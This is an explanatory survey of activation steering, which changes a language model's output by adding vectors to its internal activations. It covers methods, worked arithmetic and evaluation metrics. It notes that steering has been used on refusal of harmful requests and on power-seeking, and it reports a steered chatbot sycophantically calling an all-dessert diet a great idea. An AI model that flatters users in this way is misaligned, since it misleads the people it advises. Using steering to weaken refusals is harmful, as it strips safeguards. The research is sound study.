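# Activation steering of language models for safety and writing style, and its cost to text quality

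## Changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations

Activation steering is a way to change what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, predicts how a piece of text continues. It does this by turning the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforming them in stages. To steer the model, a developer adds another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one or more of these stages. If the vector corresponds to politeness, adding it tends to make the output more polite, and subtracting it tends to make it ruder. Steering does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

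In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave a model the opening "I hate you because". Without steering, the model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With a steering vector made from the words "Love" and "Hate", it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The researchers picked the most striking of three attempts, so the example makes the method look a little better than it is. Other researchers have since steered models towards or away from particular topics, writing styles, toxic language, truthfulness and the refusal of harmful requests.

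### What the model computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one new token at a time. Most current models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way that makes steering easy to follow. The model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The lists then pass through a series of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's list to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

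The layers do not overwrite the list. Each one computes an update and adds it on, so that after L layers the list equals the original embedding plus every update so far:

h = embedding + update₁ + update₂ + … + update_L

Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. The list may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Turner and colleagues ran their first experiments on GPT-2-XL, which uses 1,600.

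This additive design makes steering possible. Layers communicate by adding to the stream, so a developer can add a vector to it too, and later layers process the sum like any other activation. The added vector stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a single addition halfway through the model can influence every layer that follows.

### The steering formula

The basic operation is one line long:

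h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength and h′ is the activation that the rest of the model receives. The vector has as many entries as the activation. A negative α pushes the output away from the concept, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The developer also has to choose the layer and the tokens at which to add the vector.

A simple way to find v is to compare texts that show the concept with texts that do not. Suppose a model had activations of only three numbers, and a researcher recorded one activation for each of four texts:

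| Text | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite text A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Polite text B | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Average of the polite texts | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Rude text A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rude text B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average of the rude texts | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Polite average minus rude average | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The last row is the steering vector, v = (2, −1, 0). Its third entry is zero although the third number differed between the two polite texts, because that difference had nothing to do with politeness and averaging removed it. Now the model processes a new text, and its activation at the same layer is h = (1, 2, 2). Steering at α = 1 gives

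(1, 2, 2) + 1 × (2, −1, 0) = (3, 1, 2),

and steering at α = 3 gives

(1, 2, 2) + 3 × (2, −1, 0) = (7, −1, 2).

At α = 1, the first two numbers match the average of the polite texts. At α = 3, they fall outside the range of all four texts, whose highest first number was 4 and lowest second number was 1. The later layers learned from activations that real text produces, so their training did not prepare them for values far outside that range. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, a study of steered summaries, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) suggest that this is probably why a safety-trained model began to produce toxic text only at high strengths, where the quality of its writing also collapsed.

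Real steering vectors often come from the same arithmetic on a larger scale. Braun and colleagues used 100 contrastive pairs for each property, a contrastive pair being two texts that differ mainly in whether they show the target concept. With x⁺ for the text that shows it, x⁻ for the text that does not, and a(x) for the activation at the last token of a text, their vector is

v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)],

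where N is the number of pairs. Averaging the differences in this way gives the same result as subtracting the averages, as in the table. The pairing helps because whatever the two texts share, such as subject or length, largely cancels.

### Injection, removal and two types of model

Developers steer models for two different purposes, and Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues tested both in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026). Concept injection makes the output express a concept it would otherwise lack. To test this, they gave models neutral prompts such as "Tell a story" and tried to make the continuations concern one of 60 concepts, such as carrots. Concept removal keeps a concept out of output that would otherwise contain it. To test this, they used prompts designed to provoke toxic language and tried to keep the continuations non-toxic.

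Injection and removal use the same formula. For removal, the vector points from toxic text towards harmless text. But the prompt in removal strongly encourages the concept, while nothing in the prompt does so in injection. Macocco and colleagues found that methods that did well at injection could do poorly at removal.

They also ran every test on two versions of each model. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model, the type used in chatbots, is the same model after further training to follow instructions. Steering that worked on the base models often had little effect on their instruction-tuned versions. A good result on a base model is therefore weak evidence that the same steering will work on a chatbot, so it is worth checking which type a steering study used.

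### Prompting and fine-tuning

Steering is an alternative to two older ways of changing a model's behaviour, prompting and fine-tuning. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies the three methods by what the developer alters. Prompting alters the input, fine-tuning alters the weights, and steering alters the intermediate activations.

Prompting means writing an instruction or some examples into the text the model receives. It costs almost nothing and anyone can do it, but its results can change with the wording of the instruction and the order of the examples. It also can't be finely adjusted. Turner and colleagues point out that a token is either in the prompt or not, whereas a developer can raise the steering strength from 1 to 1.1.

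Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour. It can teach a model new skills, which Turner and colleagues doubt steering can do. But it takes more computing power and usually more data than steering, and it can damage abilities the model already had (catastrophic forgetting). Some variants need less computing power because they train only a small set of added weights, but they still need a training run. If the effect is too strong or too weak, the developer generally has to train the model again.

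This explains the interest in a control that needs no retraining and has an adjustable strength. Making a difference-of-averages vector only requires running the model on some example texts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made one in under five minutes on a single graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Neither takes much computation at this scale, so the more important advantage may be that the developer can switch steering off at once, adjust it for each request, and combine it with a prompt.

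Turner and colleagues also suspected that adding to a model's activations could bring out combinations of abilities that prompts might not. For example, a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may contain the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics. Yet no prompt may get it to write eloquent mathematics, because no such text appeared in its training data and the model correctly assigns it a low probability. Adding to the activations might switch on both at once, though this is hard to test.

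Steering is also less convenient than typing an instruction, because the developer must find a layer and a strength that work. It requires access to the model's activations, and Turner and colleagues noted that commercial interfaces generally did not provide this. Much of the published evidence therefore comes from models whose weights researchers can download, such as the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

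### Concepts as directions

Adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's activations can make its text more polite rather than turning it into noise. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, an assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. An activation of 1,600 numbers is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, and a direction is a line through that space along which the point can lie more or less far. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as lying at some distance along thousands of such directions at once, so a single activation could score highly for "tallness", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps even "Matterhorn".

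Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the idea into a formula that popularised the hypothesis. If W₁, W₂ and so on are the directions for different concepts, and x₁, x₂ and so on measure how strongly each concept is present, then the activation is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Suppose W₁ is the direction for politeness and a developer uses it as the steering vector. Adding αW₁ changes the first term to (x₁ + α)W₁ and leaves the others unchanged. If the hypothesis held perfectly and the vector matched the direction exactly, steering would adjust only the strength of one concept.

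The same paper, however, gives a reason to expect that steering one concept will affect others. Networks appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. This means many concept directions can be only nearly perpendicular. A later layer can measure the second concept as W₂·h, and steering shifts that measurement by α(W₁·W₂), which is zero only if the two directions are exactly perpendicular. If W₁·W₂ is 0.05, the shift is 0.05 at α = 1 and 0.5 at α = 10. On this account, steering one concept more strongly also causes larger unintended shifts in others, a form of the problem known as entanglement.

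Elhage and colleagues offer a reason why a network would store concepts as directions. Most of the computation in a network is linear, meaning that it consists of multiplying and adding, so a layer can pick out a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction, but would need several steps otherwise. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves mathematically that, in a simplified model of language, training to predict the next token favours this arrangement. The proof gives only limited support for steering because, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, it covers only the final layer, whereas steering tends to work best in the middle layers.

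Lee and colleagues also separate a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all concepts are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Ostermann and colleagues reply that steering does not require the strong form, only that concepts lie roughly along a direction that stays roughly the same from one text to the next. Successful steering is some evidence that they do. When a steering vector changes the sentiment of the output, it shows that the direction affects what the model writes, at least for the prompts in the experiment, whereas a classifier that detects sentiment in the activations shows only that the information is there.

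### Origins

Researchers were doing arithmetic on networks' internal numbers before today's language models existed. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the list of numbers for "man" from the list for "king", then adding the list for "woman", gave a result close to the list for "queen". By 2016 researchers could add a smile to a computer-generated face by shifting the numbers that represented it in a particular direction. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found a single unit in a text model that controlled the sentiment of its output. Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022, but each vector required its own optimisation run.

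Three papers from 2023 shaped much of the present field. In August, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs no optimisation and only one pair of prompts. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. In October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) made steering part of a wider programme in *Representation Engineering*. The programme, borrowed in part from neuroscience, covered both reading concepts from a model's activations and controlling them. They wrote the basic operation as R′ = R ± v and applied their methods to honesty, emotion and power-seeking, which brought the technique into AI safety research.

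Panickssery and colleagues followed in December with contrastive activation addition (later papers often cite it under Panickssery's earlier surname, Rimsky). They worked with Llama 2 Chat, a model already trained to be helpful and safe, and averaged over hundreds of contrastive pairs because a vector from a single pair is noisy. One vector represented sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the model with this vector added at a strength of 2 answered that it was a great idea, and at −2 it answered that desserts are high in sugar and fat and make a poor diet. Human readers and GPT-4 both rated the writing worse at larger strengths, so the researchers kept to a limited range.

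The same difficulty appears in longer and more realistic tasks. Braun and colleagues could shift the topic, sentiment and reading level of summaries, but at high strengths the models invented facts and then began repeating themselves. They also cite earlier experiments in which the effect varied widely between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of the one intended. The formula is simple and clearly has an effect. The questions are how much control it gives over what a model writes, how much that control harms the quality of the text and the model's other abilities, and how reliably it works across prompts, concepts and models.

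## How the main methods build and apply a steering direction

The simplest steering methods compute one vector from the model's activations on example texts and add that same vector everywhere they intervene. Others fit a formula that changes each activation by a different amount, or train a second network to produce the change from a written description.

### Averages

Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition (CAA) builds its contrastive pairs from multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model is told that its developers would like it to use more slang and asked whether it consents. Answer A is yes and B is no. The researchers append "A" to one copy of the question and "B" to another, run the model on both, and record the activation at the letter. The steering vector is the average, across pairs, of the activation at the letter that shows the behaviour minus the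 activation at the other letter.

The two texts in a pair differ by a single token, the letter A or B, so little besides the behaviour can affect the vector. The letter itself can still affect it, because activations at "A" always differ from activations at "B". This difference averages out only if the behaviour matches A about as often as B.

To choose a layer, the researchers added and subtracted the vector at each layer and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion version. The activations for the two kinds of answer separate fairly abruptly about a third of the way through the model, so vectors from earlier layers carry little information about the behaviour. To steer the model, CAA adds αv to the residual stream at the chosen layer, at every token after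 the user's prompt.

DiffMean (difference in means) does not use paired texts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested it in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares steering methods on 500 concepts. For each concept, they took 72 texts that express it and 72 that do not, averaged the activations of all the tokens in each set, and subtracted one average from the other, as in the politeness example.

Unpaired texts are convenient, but they make the vector more likely to capture differences unrelated to the concept. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while the model to be steered wrote those without it, mostly in response to different instructions. The vector may therefore capture differences between the two models' writing as well as the concept. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a later comparison of 23 methods, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had one model answer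 each instruction twice, once with the concept and once without.

Wu and colleagues also rescaled v to length 1, so its length no longer indicates how far to push. To set α, they found the largest value of h·v on a set of test texts, which is the furthest any token's activation lies along the direction, and multiplied it by a factor. They tried 14 factors for each concept. For example, if the maximum is 40 and the factor is 0.5, then α = 20.

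### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Wu and colleagues applied it to the texts that express the concept. They subtracted the mean activation m from each activation and took

v = the vector w of length 1 that maximises Σ [w · (hᵢ − m)]².

This calculation doesn't compare texts that have the concept with texts that lack it. The two polite texts in the earlier example had activations (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), with a mean of (3, 1, 1). Subtracting the mean leaves (−1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 1), so the first principal component is about (0.71, 0, 0.71). The difference of averages was (2, −1, 0). PCA gives the third number, which was unrelated to politeness, as much weight as the first, and gives the second no weight. With more texts, PCA would find the concept only if the texts varied mainly in how strongly they expressed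 it.

Linear artificial tomography (LAT), which comes from Zou and colleagues, applies PCA to differences between activations. In AxBench's version, the researchers pair activations at random and scale each difference to length 1:

δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖.

The steering vector is the first principal component of all the differences δ between randomly paired activations. If half of the activations come from texts with the concept, about half of the pairs will match an activation with the concept to one without it, and their differences should share a component along the concept. These differences can point either way along it, but their signs don't matter because PCA squares them. For the same reason, neither PCA nor LAT fixes the sign of its vector, so the developer has to test whether adding or subtracting it strengthens the concept.

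DiffMean, PCA and LAT all use the basic formula h′ = h + αv at one layer, for every token.

### Inference-time intervention

Inference-time intervention (ITI) uses a classifier to decide where to act. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models answer truthfully when a question invites a common misconception. They worked inside the attention part of each layer, where several heads run in parallel. Each head produces a short list of numbers, then the layer combines the lists and adds the result to the residual stream.

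The researchers ran the model on questions followed by true or false answers and recorded the output o of every head at the last token. For each head they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates

p(answer is true) = sigmoid(θ · o),

where θ is a list of learned weights and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Many of the probes did no better than guessing, so the researchers steered only the heads whose probes did best on answers held back from training. In LLaMA-7B they chose 48 heads. The intervention on each one is

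o′ = o + ασv,

where v is a direction of length 1 and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. Because of σ, the strength α counts standard deviations, and one value can serve heads with very different scales. With σ = 0.2 and α = 15, the strength they chose for LLaMA-7B, the output moves by 3.

In most of Li and colleagues' experiments, the classifier only selects the heads, and the direction v runs from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones. They also tested the classifier's weights θ as the direction, and the two can differ considerably. Suppose true and false answers differ by 1 on average in each of two numbers, but the first number also varies widely among answers of the same kind. The classifier will rely mostly on the second number, which separates true from false answers more reliably, whereas the difference of means moves both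 equally. Not all later studies use the difference of means. Macocco and colleagues, for example, take the direction from the classifier.

ITI adds the same vector for each new token, so a developer can store that vector in the model's bias terms, which are constants that the layers already add. Steering then takes no extra computation, but changing its strength means editing the model again.

### Matching distributions with Linear AcT

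Adding a constant moves a whole group of activations without changing how widely they spread. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, measured the spread in Gemma-2-2B and found that it differs between toxic and non-toxic sentences. Their method, Linear AcT (for activation transport), corrects the spread as well as the average. It treats each unit separately, a unit being one of the numbers that make up an activation, and replaces the unit's value a with

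T(a) = ωa + β.

To fit ω and β, the researchers collect the unit's values on source sentences, such as toxic ones, and on the same number of target sentences, such as non-toxic ones. Each value is an average over the tokens of a sentence. They sort both lists and match the lowest source value with the lowest target value, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. This matching comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the least cost. The line that best fits the matched values has

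ω = Σ ãb̃ / Σ ã² and β = m_b − ωm_a,

where m_a and m_b are the source and target means, and ã and b̃ are the sorted values with those means subtracted. (The formula printed in the paper divides by Σ b̃², which does not minimise the squared error that the researchers define.)

Suppose a unit takes the values 0, 4 and 8 on three toxic sentences, and 9, 10 and 11 on three non-toxic ones. The means are 4 and 10, so a difference-of-means method adds 6 to the unit's value. Linear AcT computes ω = (4 + 0 + 4) / (16 + 0 + 16) = 0.25 and β = 10 − 0.25 × 4 = 9.

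| Value before steering | After adding 6 | After Linear AcT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 14 | 11 |

Both methods produce the right average. But adding 6 puts two of the three values well outside the 9 to 11 range of non-toxic sentences, and later layers may handle such values badly. Linear AcT matches the targets exactly only because the values in this example lie exactly on a line, while real values scatter around the fitted line.

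The strength, written λ, blends the old value with the new one:

a′ = (1 − λ)a + λT(a).

At λ = 0 the unit does not change, and at λ = 1 it moves all the way to its target. At λ = 0.5, the value 8 becomes 9.5. The scale therefore has a natural end point, which the α of ordinary steering lacks.

Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps one layer at a time, each to the activations the model produces with the earlier maps in place. Otherwise the later maps would correct for a shift that the earlier ones had already made. They apply the maps at every token, and they found that the most suitable place to do so is at the normalisation layers, which rescale activations between the other parts of the model. They typically fit the maps to only a few hundred sentences, which provide few extreme values, so the fit is least reliable at the extremes. They leave values outside the observed source range unchanged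 when removing a concept, but transform every value when injecting one.

Linear AcT stores only two numbers per unit, or about 0.9 megabytes for the normalisation layers of Gemma-2-2B. Once λ is fixed, a developer can merge the maps into the model's existing weights. The method's main simplification is to map each unit separately, so it can match every unit's distribution and still miss a concept that depends on how two units vary together.

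### Features from a sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of concept directions, a researcher could try to recover all the directions first and then choose one to steer with. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature values, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

fⱼ = s(h · eⱼ + bⱼ)

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

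Here eⱼ is the encoder vector for feature j, dⱼ is its decoder vector, bⱼ is a constant, and s is a function that sets low values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so only a few features are active for each token. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

To steer with feature j, a developer adds its decoder vector:

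h′ = h + αdⱼ.

Some researchers instead clamp the feature, holding its value at a chosen level c. The change is then (c − fⱼ)dⱼ. With c = 10, the change is 8dⱼ for a token whose feature value is 2, and zero for a token whose feature value is already 10.

An SAE learns from unlabelled text, so nobody has to list the concepts beforehand, and one training run yields thousands of possible steering vectors. Wu and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Finding the right feature is difficult. One way is to choose a feature by its label, which is usually written by a language model, but Wu and colleagues note that these labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. As an alternative, they used labelled examples to pick the feature whose values best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Both approaches choose a feature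 by the inputs that activate it, but steering depends on how its decoder vector changes the output, which may not match those inputs.

### Interventions learned by gradient descent

None of the calculations so far takes account of what the model writes once the vector is in place. Learned interventions do. Training begins with an arbitrary vector, adds it to the activations, and measures how probable the steered model finds a response y that expresses the concept:

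loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, earlier tokens; steered activations).

Gradient descent, the procedure that also trains language models, then adjusts the vector to lower this loss. The model's own weights stay fixed.

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), which Wu and colleagues introduced alongside AxBench, trains one vector w both to detect a concept and to produce it. Each token gets a detection score, ReLU(hᵢ · w), where the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, the intervention is

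hᵢ′ = hᵢ + (average of the k highest scores in the text) × w.

If k = 2 and the scores for four tokens are 0, 6, 0.5 and 4, every token receives 5w. An extra penalty pushes the remaining scores, here 0 and 0.5, towards zero, so that only a few tokens have high scores for the concept. On a text without the concept, all the scores should be low, so the intervention should nearly vanish. After training, ReFT-r1 steers with the basic formula h′ = h + αw, and a token's score no longer affects how much of w is added to it.

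LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning), a 2024 method from an overlapping team, changes part of the activation and leaves the rest alone. Its formula is

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh),

where R, W and b are learned. R selects a few directions, four in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. Rh gives the activation's current coordinates along those directions, and Wh + b gives the coordinates it should have. The formula subtracts the first from the second and adds the difference back. In a case with one direction, R = (1, 0, 0), and a fixed target of 5, the activations (1, 2, 2) and (4, 2, 2) both become (5, 2, 2). One has moved by 4 and the other by 1.

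In that comparison, LoReFT acts at four layers of the model, on the first and last five tokens of the prompt. It trains only on responses that express the concept and has no strength setting in the usual sense. AxBench classifies it as fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues classify it as steering, which fits the definition used here because LoReFT changes activations and leaves the original weights unchanged.

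RePS (reference-free preference steering) learns from a comparison between two responses to the same instruction. One response, y⁺, expresses the concept and the other, y⁻, does not. Leaving out some weighting, the loss has the form

loss = −log sigmoid(β[s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)]),

where s(y) is the average log-probability per token that the steered model assigns to a response, and β is a constant. Only the gap between the two responses counts, so a vector that makes both more probable by the same amount gains nothing. With the ordinary loss, it would gain by making y⁺ more probable for any reason, including features that have nothing to do with the concept. "Reference-free" means that training does not compare these probabilities with those of a second, unsteered copy of the model. The result is again a vector that the developer adds with strength α.

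### Imitating a prompt

A prompt also changes the activations of the text that follows it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this change directly. They gave a model a question together with an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and kept its answer. They then ran the model on the same answer with and without the instruction. For each token of the answer, the instruction's contribution is

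Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it).

In Llama-3.2-3B, the contribution was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, which no constant vector can reproduce. Their method, PSR (prompt steering replacement), therefore adds a gate:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(h · w + b) · z.

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b are learned values that set how much of it each token receives. If b = −1 and three tokens have h · w equal to 3, 0.5 and −2, the gate values are 2, 0 and 0. At α = 1.5, the first token receives 3z and the others receive nothing.

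PSR can train on the probability of the response, as ReFT-r1 does. More distinctively, it can instead minimise the squared difference between the steered activations and the prompted ones. One version, S-PSR, steers at a single layer, but its training also counts the errors at every later layer. Another, A-PSR, has a separate gate and direction at every layer and trains them together. Before training, researchers can discard responses that did not follow the instruction or became incoherent. PSR then learns only from responses where the prompt worked, so it could in principle become more reliable than the prompt itself.

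The design assumes that a prompt acts along one direction per layer, and that the current activation contains enough information to set the amount. This seems a fair approximation for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, where, from layer 10 onwards, A-PSR's activations were closer to those from the original prompt than were the activations from a differently worded prompt for the same trait. For some formatting instructions, training barely reduced the error, so one direction was probably not enough. Heyman and Vandeputte got better results on those instructions by training on the probability of the response. They also found that constant vectors trained at every layer to match the prompted activations came fairly close to those activations. Later layers may redistribute the effect of a constant vector among the tokens, which would make the gate less important when steering covers all layers.

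### Interventions from a written description

Most of these methods need new examples and a new calculation for every concept. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces settings for another network, can avoid this. HyperSteer, from 2025, takes a description c of the concept and the model's activations on the prompt x, and produces a steering vector:

v = H(c, activations on x), h′ = h + αv.

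Training covers many concepts at once. For each example, the hypernetwork H receives a concept description and a prompt, and training adjusts H so that the resulting vector makes a suitable response more probable. After training, a developer can get a vector for a new concept by describing it, without collecting any examples. Because the prompt is also an input, the same description can produce different vectors for a recipe and a piece of code.

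FLAS (flow-based activation steering), by Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, moves the activation in several small steps and recalculates the direction before each one. Its network computes a velocity u(h, t, c), which depends on the current activation h, the time t since the movement began, and the description c. With N steps and a total time T, each step is

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · u(hₖ, tₖ, c).

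T acts as the steering strength. If the velocity u were the same everywhere, the steps would add up to Tu, which is ordinary steering with α = T. The two methods differ when the velocity changes along the way. For example, if a single number h starts at 4 and has velocity 10 − h, three steps of 0.5 (T = 1.5) move it to 7, then 8.5, then 9.25, slowing as it approaches 10. A single step of 1.5 would take it to 13.

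Jin and colleagues used three steps at layer 20 of Gemma 2 models. Their network has one attention part for the description and another for the preceding tokens, so each token can follow its own path. They trained it on responses that express the concepts, with no contrasting texts, and picked T at random between 0.5 and 2 for each training step so that the network would work at a range of strengths. They also added a penalty for moving activations in similar directions for different concepts. The network for Gemma-2-2B has 97.6 million parameters, compared with 2,304 numbers in an ordinary steering vector for that model. A network this large makes sense only for a developer who wants to steer many concepts.

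### Data, training and placement compared

The same method can be applied at different points in a model. Panickssery and colleagues add the CAA vector at one layer of the residual stream, while Macocco and colleagues apply CAA at the output of every attention layer. Strengths also cannot be compared across methods, because a strength of 1 means adding one full average difference in CAA, shifting each head by one standard deviation in ITI, and moving activations all the way to the target in Linear AcT.

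Researchers also disagree about which methods adapt to the text. Jin and colleagues list ReFT-r1 as adaptive, although it adapts only in training. Among the methods described here, Yang and colleagues credit only PSR with adaptive strength, although the changes made by LoReFT and FLAS also depend on the activation. The last column of the table below is based on the methods' formulas rather than on these labels. The set-ups in the table come from the original papers for CAA, ITI and Linear AcT, and mainly from Yang and colleagues' work on Gemma-2-2B for the other methods. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. Other methods rotate activations or act only on certain inputs, mainly to limit side effects.

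| Method | Data for one concept | Preparation | Where it acts | Does the change adapt to the activation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Hundreds of question pairs | One pass over the examples | One layer, tokens after the prompt | No |
| DiffMean | 72 texts with the concept, 72 without | One pass | One layer, every token | No |
| PCA | 72 texts with the concept | One pass | One layer, every token | No |
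| LAT | 72 texts with the concept, 72 without | One pass | One layer, every token | No |
| ITI | 40 to several hundred labelled examples | One pass, plus a small classifier per head | Selected attention heads, each new token | No |
| Linear AcT | Hundreds of sentences of each kind | About twice the work of one pass | Usually all normalisation layers, every token | Yes, separately for each unit |
| SAE feature | None, if a suitable labelled feature exists | None per concept, but someone must first train the SAE | One layer, every token | Only with clamping |
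| ReFT-r1 | 72 texts with the concept, 72 without | 3 epochs | One layer, every token | Only in training |
| LoReFT | 72 texts with the concept | 24 epochs | Four layers, first and last five prompt tokens | Yes |
| RePS | 72 contrastive pairs | 18 epochs | One layer | No |
| PSR | 72 responses to a steering prompt | 15 epochs | One layer or all layers, by token | Yes, through the gate |
| HyperSteer | A description, after training on 500 concepts | 10 epochs, shared by all concepts | One layer | The vector varies with the prompt |
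| FLAS | A description, after training on 500 concepts | Up to 80,000 training steps, shared by all concepts | One layer, every token | Yes, at every step |

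## Measuring whether a concept appears and whether the text is still good

Macocco and colleagues used Linear AcT to make SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, write about carrots. One output began "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" and kept repeating that sentence. The text is plainly about carrots, so it scores high on a measure that checks only whether the concept appears. But it is useless as writing, and its fluency score was very low.

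Evaluations of steering therefore need to separate four properties. Concept presence is how clearly the output expresses the target concept. Fluency is how natural and well formed the text is, whatever its subject. Relevance is whether the text responds to the instruction. For example, if a model steered toward carrots is asked about train times, a well-written paragraph about carrots is fluent and contains the concept but is not relevant. General capability is how well the model can still do other tasks, such as recalling facts or solving mathematics problems. A researcher can rate the first three properties from a single response but needs separate tests to measure capability.

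### Scores from 0 to 2

In AxBench, an LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) rates each response three times, once for each of the first three properties. Yang and colleagues use the same judge and the same rubrics:

| Score | Concept presence | Fluency | Relevance to the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | Highly unnatural, for example incomprehensible or repetitive | Unrelated |
| 1 | Present but not obvious | Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | Slightly or indirectly related |
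| 2 | Clearly present | Almost perfect | Clearly and directly related |

Each rubric includes an instruction to disregard the other properties. The relevance rubric covers only topic, so a response that gives the wrong date for a battle can still score 2 if the question was about that battle. Macocco and colleagues adapted these rubrics, but their concept score is less separate from the other properties, because only text that includes the concept naturally can score 2. For concept removal, they reversed the scale, so that 2 means no toxic content, 1 means hints of it, and 0 means explicit toxicity.

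Including the target concept can also make a response less relevant to the prompt. If the prompt is "Tell a secret" and the target concept is carrots, a response about carrots will usually be a little less relevant than one without them. Some loss of relevance therefore comes from doing what the developer asked, and does not show that steering has damaged the model.

These scores usually come from short texts. AxBench stops each response at 128 tokens. Macocco and colleagues stopped at 100 and found that allowing 300 made little difference to their comparisons. But some failures appear only in long responses. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of CAA, reran unfinished responses with a limit of 4,096 tokens. In 12 of 288 matched sets of three, at least one response still had not ended. All 12 came from Llama 3.1. The study removed these sets before judging, so its average scores leave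 out some of the most obvious failures.

### The harmonic mean

Wu and colleagues combine the scores for concept presence (C), relevance (I, for instruction) and fluency (F) with a harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

and the result is 0 if any of the three scores is 0. Like its parts, the overall score runs from 0 to 2. For a response that scores 2, 1 and 2, it is

3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 3 / 2 = 1.5.

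A response that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets a combined score of 0. An ordinary average would give it 1.33, more than the 1 that a mediocre but readable response would get for three scores of 1.

| Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

The harmonic mean prevents a method from making up for gibberish with a strong concept score. However, the last two rows show that text scores 0 both when steering has ruined it and when steering has had no effect, although the first case needs a lower strength and the second a higher one. A low overall score is therefore hard to interpret without the three scores it combines.

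Yang and colleagues calculate the overall score for each response before averaging across responses, and this order also affects the result. Suppose one response scores 2, 2 and 0 on the three properties, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Each has an overall score of 0, so the average is 0. Averaging each property first would give 1, 2 and 1, with a harmonic mean of 1.2, even though neither response is any good.

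The overall score also determines the strength at which researchers compare methods. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the strength that scored highest on five instructions and reported the result on another five. A developer who gives fluency more weight than the harmonic mean does would choose a lower strength and might rank the methods differently.

### Agreement between judges and people

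LLM judges are only useful if their scores resemble those of human readers. For AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered responses. The LLM judge agreed with these people about as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57), but that agreement was only moderate.

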